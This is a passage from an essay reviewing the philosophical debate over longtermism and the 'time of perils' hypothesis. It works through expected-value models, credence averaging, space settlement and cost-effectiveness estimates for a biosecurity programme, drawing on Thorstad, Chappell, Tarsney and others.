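**Space settlement.** People on one planet could survive a catastrophe on another. Thorstad agrees that settlement would greatly reduce natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the total. On Ord's figures, removing them would still leave a risk of about 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars could resist a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth, and he suspects that people who designed a pandemic to kill everyone could get it to other planets.

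Settlements around distant stars would be better protected, because nothing could reach them faster than light and they might have years of warning. But spreading that far would take many millennia, and with a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity would probably be extinct by then. Thorstad is more convincing about AI than about pandemics. The long journey to Mars would act as a quarantine against a disease that spread by accident, though an attacker could release a disease in both places.

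### The argument from protective AI

In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions that AI might end the time of perils, for example by placing civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk, but he sets the idea aside as too complicated for one paper. So even if all his objections succeed, they leave a leading argument for the hypothesis unanswered.

A 2023 report by David Bernard for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examines that argument directly. Bernard lists eighteen premises that a strong version of it may need. Five of them concern whether AI would make humanity safe:

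- Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks.
- It can stop misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever gains control of it.
- No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

Each is open to doubt. Preventing biological attacks might require more surveillance than people will accept, and wars between great powers might be harder to prevent than natural disasters. AI could also speed up arms races or the development of other dangerous technologies. Bernard thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, and says someone who relies on it alone might have to act on a probability below 1 per cent.

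That isn't an estimate of the chance that AI will make humanity safe. The full list also includes premises about the welfare of future animals, the value of digital minds and the truth of totalism, which Thorstad grants. The five premises above also aren't independent, since a system that could prevent every pandemic could probably stop a rival AI too. Bernard doesn't assign probabilities to them, and says that some of the eighteen may be unnecessary.

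Another commenter in the thread started by Mathers asks why longtermists who are pessimistic about aligning AI don't give their money to malaria charities instead. In the model, a high risk from AI is no reason to do so if surviving AI brings lasting safety, because each percentage point removed from the risk is then worth a hundred centuries, whether the risk is 10 per cent or 50. The question is a fair challenge to people who think that alignment will never succeed, because they can't also rely on aligned AI to remove the other risks.

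### Paths between the extremes

Risk could also fall gradually, or fall and then rise again. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written by Muñoz Morán for the same organisation, compares several such paths. Its model uses years instead of centuries and lets the value of each year grow. Besides constant risk and a single time of perils, it includes risk that decays exponentially and a future with two "great filters", dangerous periods separated by a long calm.

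The table gives the value of cutting risk by 0.01 per cent of its existing level for five years. The unit is one year of human life worldwide as it was in 2023. In the last column, the value of a year grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction.

| Risk path | Every year equally valuable | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
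| Exponential decay | 0.0005 | 0.56 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 44,100 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 |

With constant value, the cut in risk is about eighteen times as valuable under the time of perils as under constant risk. This gap is much smaller than the one between 5 and 6,400 centuries because it depends on how safe the later world is. In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, risk falls after a century to 0.01 per cent per year, or still about 1 per cent per century. In the century model, a fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent after this century gives a similar factor of twenty. With cubic growth, the gap is a factor of about 160,000, since most of the value then lies in the distant future.

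The decaying path does little better than constant risk, so a forecast that risk will fall supports a large estimate only if the fall is fast. If risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every century, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving the whole decline. If it halves every ten centuries, the chance is about 4 per cent, and if it halves every twenty, the chance is about 0.2 per cent.

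A second great filter, by contrast, lowers the value by less than a fifth. The time of perils hypothesis can therefore allow for an occasional return of danger, but not a regular one. If a 20 per cent risk of extinction came back once every hundred centuries, humanity could expect to last only about 500 centuries, even with no risk in between.

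## Allowing for uncertainty about future risk

Surviving this century is worth 5 centuries of human life if total risk stays at 20 per cent per century, and 6,400 if it falls to 0.01 per cent after three centuries. Nobody knows which forecast is closer to the truth. An estimate can include both by working out the value under each one and weighting it by its credence, meaning how probable the estimator thinks it is. With 99 per cent credence in constant risk and 1 per cent in the time of perils, surviving this century is worth

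0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 6,400 ≈ 69 centuries.

The forecast with 1 per cent of the credence supplies 93 per cent of the total.

The calculation averages values, not risks, and this changes the result. The two forecasts of later risk average 19.8 per cent per century, and a constant risk of 19.8 per cent again makes survival worth only about five centuries. If the forecasts also disagree about this century's risks, the estimator should calculate a project's whole benefit under each forecast before averaging.

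Tarsney (2022) points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that uncertainty about a constant rate also makes the expected risk fall with time, even if nothing makes the world safer, because each period that humanity survives is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose rates of 20 per cent and 0.01 per cent per century are equally likely. This century's risk is then about 10 per cent. People alive ten centuries from now could be 90 per cent confident in the lower rate, and would put the next century's risk at about 2 per cent.

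### The 1 per cent argument

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (October 2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell uses this kind of averaging against Thorstad. He argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Thorstad's 2022 paper had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that high risk may tell against the overwhelming importance of reducing it. Chappell replies that "probably false" isn't enough, and that a critic has to show that the scenario most favourable to longtermism is vanishingly unlikely, unless another scenario has equally high stakes in the opposite direction and cancels it out.

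One reader objected that a believer in the time of perils must be just as overconfident as a sceptic, because humanity can have a vast future only if the risk in some distant century is tiny. The reader withdrew the objection in the comments on Chappell's post after realising that risk need only fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of centuries survived. The chance of lasting N centuries is then also roughly 1/N, and the expected length of the future has no upper limit.

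The withdrawal was too great a concession in the case of a future on Earth. If the chance of lasting N centuries is exactly 1/N, the expected length of the future over Bostrom's ten million centuries is only about 17 centuries, because the sum of these chances grows slowly. A gradual decline of this kind supports enormous estimates only if later centuries are worth far more than this one.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar argument with much larger numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity could reduce existential risk to almost nothing, and a 10 per cent chance that it would get that far after escaping one catastrophe and before another struck. Background risk then makes preventing the first catastrophe a hundred times less valuable. But if Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives has even a 0.01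 per cent chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸. Lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ saves an expected 10²⁸ lives, or 10²⁶ after dividing by a hundred.

Bentham's Bulldog takes a less extreme figure of 10³⁰ future lives, gives it a 1 per cent chance of being right, and divides by a hundred for each of two of Thorstad's objections. A one-in-a-billion reduction in risk still saves 10¹⁵ lives in expectation. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that Thorstad's corrections lower the estimate by a few orders of magnitude, when they would need to lower it by dozens.

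Vasco Grilo had applied the same reasoning to the biosecurity programme in a comment on Thorstad's 2023 blog post about background risk. Grilo supposes that total risk is 10 per cent per century for three centuries and then almost zero, and that the programme lowers biological risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent for one century. Cumulative risk over the three centuries falls from 27.1000 to 27.0919 per cent, so about four-fifths of the reduction remains after accounting for the other risks. With 10²⁸ future lives at stake, the programme saves roughly four trillion lives per dollar. Even if the time of perils hypothesis has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the programme still saves about four lives per dollar in expectation, while the best global health charities spend about $4,000 per life saved.

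Grilo also noted that this result depends heavily on the assumed level of biological risk. If that risk is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the programme at that credence is only about as good as the health charities. Thorstad replied that his objection about future population would keep much of its force even if risk soon fell.

### The "nontrivial probability gambit"

Thorstad (2025) replied to Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog on 26 December in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He accuses them of a "nontrivial probability gambit", by which he means giving a disputed claim a probability large enough to rescue longtermism without offering substantial new evidence for it.

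Thorstad's first complaint is that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes. According to Pascal's Wager, we should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss. The usual reply is that there might equally be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Answering one such scenario with another settles nothing, so he thinks the only way to make progress is to argue about which is more plausible.

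He also thinks that specific claims about the far future should start with tiny probabilities. Countless such claims compete, and they can't all be true. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis behind the largest estimates combine several claims:

- Existential risk this century is about 10 to 20 per cent.
- It will fall within a few centuries.
- It will fall by four or five orders of magnitude.
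- It will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1 per cent, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. But the first claim, that current risk is high, shouldn't count against Chappell, because the objection from background risk itself depends on it. The relevant figure is therefore the probability of the other three claims given the first. Those three are also linked, since a technology able to cut risk ten-thousandfold might well keep it low.

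The carols are a poor comparison for a similar reason. In the comments on Thorstad's post, David Mathers points out that existential risk could fall in many ways, whereas the carol scenario is extremely specific. People also generally want to avoid disasters and will keep trying to, while hardly anyone wants endless carols. Mathers still thinks Thorstad may be right that the probability is minute, but would side with Chappell if "very low" means less than about one in 10,000.

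Thorstad's remaining objection is that longtermists use this argument repeatedly. Each small probability reduces the expected value by orders of magnitude, and longtermists also use the argument to answer doubts about population, about acting on tiny chances and about competing moral duties. He allows that it may work once, depending on the numbers, but doubts that it can work a dozen times.

This is also the plan of his book *Beyond Longtermism*, which combines many moderate objections, each meant to lower the longtermist estimate by some orders of magnitude. In an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad described the book as his next project and said it would end with a case for short- and medium-term alternatives. By December he was calling it a manuscript.

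### Who has to argue for the probability

Chappell replied that Thorstad's post misrepresented him. He said that his article explained how expected value works, and that the 1 per cent was an illustration for readers who already found something like it reasonable. The error he had in mind, which he now calls the "best model fallacy", is to calculate expected value using only the model judged most likely to be true.

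Chappell also rejects the idea that his side bears the burden of proof. People start from different views about what is plausible. He finds Carl Shulman's reasons for expecting lasting safety fairly convincing, and thinks it extreme to assume, as he believes Thorstad does, that humanity could not settle other star systems within two thousand years. He says neither he nor Thorstad can treat his own starting point as the default and demand that the other refute it. An unlikely claim can also be worth acting on, just as it can be worth insuring a house against fire.

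Thorstad answered on 29 December that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters. He leaves his own probabilities out of his papers because their arguments don't establish them, and he calls the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" so that readers can decide how weak it is. Mathers thought this missed part of the complaint, because an author can keep a personal probability private and still tell readers that, on expected value theory, the hypothesis must be extremely improbable for the objection to succeed.

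Chappell is right about that, and Thorstad's 2022 conclusion needed the qualification. But the principle doesn't justify the figure of 1 per cent. Another commenter, TFD, adds that the principle doesn't guarantee a high total either, since many moderate losses elsewhere could outweigh one large but improbable gain.

### What 1 per cent buys

The $250 billion biosecurity programme shows how much the results depend on the other numbers. The table holds the population at ten billion people on Earth and varies only the credence in the time of perils, assigning the remaining credence to a constant 20 per cent risk. The first cost column uses the 2008 survey's 2 per cent risk from engineered pandemics. The second uses Model 3, which extrapolates from past wars and terrorist attacks.

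| Credence in the time of perils | Value of surviving this century, in centuries | Cost per life-year, survey | Cost per life-year, Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $250 | $36,000–100,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 11 | $110 | $16,000–44,000 |
| 1 per cent | 69 | $18 | $2,600–7,200 |
| 10 per cent | 645 | $2 | $280–780 |
| 100 per cent | 6,400 | $0.20 | $28–78 |

Chappell's 1 per cent is more than enough to beat the $100 benchmark on the survey's figure, but on Model 3 the programme needs a credence of between 28 and 78 per cent. So for a future on Earth, a small chance of lasting safety may not be enough to beat the benchmark.

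Space settlement changes this. Greaves and MacAskill estimate 10¹⁹ lives per century for the Solar System, a billion times their figure for Earth. If humanity reached that population and kept it for 10,000 centuries, the future would hold 10²⁵ life-years. The programme has to save 2.5 billion life-years in expectation to match the benchmark, so it needs only a 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of making the difference between that future and extinction.

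In Model 3, the programme has a 0.5 to 1.4 in a million chance of preventing extinction this century. Humanity then has a 64 per cent chance of surviving the two dangerous centuries that follow. A credence of less than one in a billion in the safe, settled future is therefore enough. With 1 per cent credence in lasting safety, and a one-in-a-million chance of filling the Solar System given that safety, a life-year costs about $3 to $8. If humanity would instead fill the Milky Way, the required credence is a million times smaller.

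Anyone who resists this conclusion by arguing about probabilities has to defend a figure below one in a billion. Neither Thorstad's general point that most specific claims about the future are improbable nor the claim that settlement is conceivable is enough to show whether the probability is above or below that figure.

A reader commented on Bentham's Bulldog's post that this is no longer the argument longtermists began with. The original case needed dangerous technology and a large future population. The revised case also needs a technology that can remove nearly all other risks, which makes it less persuasive to people, including funders, who don't believe in superintelligence.

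### Whether a project can change the odds

A large future can be fairly likely and still be very hard to make more likely. A commenter who debated this with Chappell gives an extreme case where a project prevents humanity's extinction, but humanity goes extinct one second later anyway. With ten billion people alive, the project has gained 317 years of human life, however long humanity might have lasted. The commenter expects most projects to add little to the probability of the very best futures, because a project's effect on a future's probability shrinks faster than the value of that future grows.

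Chappell answers that this describes only the cases in which preventing extinction achieves little. If avoiding extinction this century would secure a safe future in some credible cases, those cases dominate the average. The commenter replies that people choose the weights for such cases without regard to the stakes and rarely give any model much less than an equal weight, so the most extreme model determines the result.

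The calculations above assume that a prevented extinction stays prevented, apart from the ordinary risk in later centuries. If nine out of ten of the attacks that the programme stops would succeed later anyway, its benefit falls to about a tenth. That would matter a lot for the Earth-bound estimates. But almost every prevented extinction would have to be only a postponement to offset a population a billion times larger, and such a strong claim needs its own evidence.

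### Tarsney's model

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on a public health programme that produces 10,000 years of healthy life with spending it on pandemic research that makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. To estimate how much more likely, he supposes that devoting all human labour to survival for those thousand years would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. $1 million pays for ten people's work for a year, which is about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this estimate is far too pessimistic, but he wants assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

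After the thousand years, humanity spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The value of the research is

p × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) × e⁻ʳᵗ dt,

where p is the rise in the chance of survival, E is the value of a year of life on Earth, S is the value of a year around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t. The last factor is the chance that the benefit has lasted until then. Here r is an annual rate, and covers both later extinctions and the arrival of another civilisation that would have filled humanity's place anyway. Tarsney assumes six billion people on Earth and 300 million around each star. His results, as multiples of the value of the health programme, are:

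| Annual rate, r | With space settlement | On Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 per cent | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 per cent | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 per cent | 47 million | 0.01 |

If humanity settles space, the research is the better option when r is below about 0.0135 per cent a year, or 1.3 per cent per century. A constant risk of 20 per cent per century is about sixteen times too high. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about 1.2 in a hundred million a year, though less pessimistic assumptions about the research and the future population would raise this limit greatly.

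Tarsney asks what minimum credence a reasonable person should give to favourable values of r, because he thinks it a mistake to choose just one value. Suppose settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, r has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being 0.0001 per cent or less. Those two credences alone make the research about 47 times as valuable as the health programme. Adding small credences in faster travel and in stars that each support 10²⁵ simulated lives at a time raises the figure to 160 billion.

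Thorstad objects that settlers would not leave each new planet at once. If they wait a thousand years before moving on to a star five light years away, humanity expands at only a two-hundredth of the speed of light, and r has to be below about 0.00145 per cent a year. At Tarsney's original threshold, the health programme would then be nearly 5,000 times as valuable as the research. (Thorstad gives 500, which seems to be a slip.)

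Slower settlement also reduces Tarsney's figure of 47 to about 0.04, which makes the research less valuable than the health programme. But an estimate should also average over possible speeds of settlement, and Thorstad would have to be about 98 per cent confident in the slower speed to keep the figure below one. Even if he were certain of it, restoring Tarsney's one-in-a-million chance of the simulated lives would make the research over a hundred million times as valuable as the health programme.

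### Limits on tiny probabilities

By this stage the case for longtermism depends on outcomes that almost certainly won't happen. Tarsney measures this by removing an equal amount of probability from the best and worst outcomes of each option and finding the smallest amount that changes how the options rank. He suggests that this amount could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less on pessimistic assumptions and 10⁻⁸ or more on optimistic ones. He concludes that longtermism survives if people simply maximise expected value, but that it may require them to be fanatical, meaning willing to give up a solid benefit for a minute chance of an astronomical one.

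Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. Thorstad cites thresholds of about 10⁻⁵ from Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from Bradley Monton. In Model 3, the biosecurity programme's chance of success is below Condorcet's threshold and close to Borel's, even without assumptions about the far future. In the Solar System example above, the chance of securing the large future is between 3 and 9 in 10¹⁵, which is above Monton's threshold.

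Suppose the case for the programme also depends on a moral assumption with 1 per cent credence, and suppose (controversially) that moral doubts multiply like factual ones. The probability then falls below Monton's threshold, and the cost rises to between $280 and $780 per life-year. Thorstad's complaint about repetition is strongest here, because assuming a larger future, in the Milky Way rather than the Solar System, would make the programme cheap again but wouldn't bring the probability back above the threshold.

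Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities needn't be so small for society as a whole. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against one-in-a-million risks of death, and Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion of well-aimed spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. In Tarsney's example, the chance rises from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a single grant to one in a hundred for all of humanity's labour. Thorstad accepts the reply for ordinary uncertainty about whether a project will work. He thinks it fails once the benefit also depends on radical claims about the future and disputed claims in philosophy, because acting together makes a project more likely to succeed but doesn't make any of those claims more likely to be true.

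Greaves and MacAskill also argue that when the stakes are very high and no serious moral constraint stands in the way, people ought to choose something close to the best option, even if their other commitments suffer somewhat. Thorstad points out that this duty applies only if projects for the far future are much better than the alternatives. If the estimated value of biosecurity shrinks until it is only slightly better than bed nets, a donor who simply maximises expected value may still have reason to choose biosecurity, but the estimate can't support the stronger duty.
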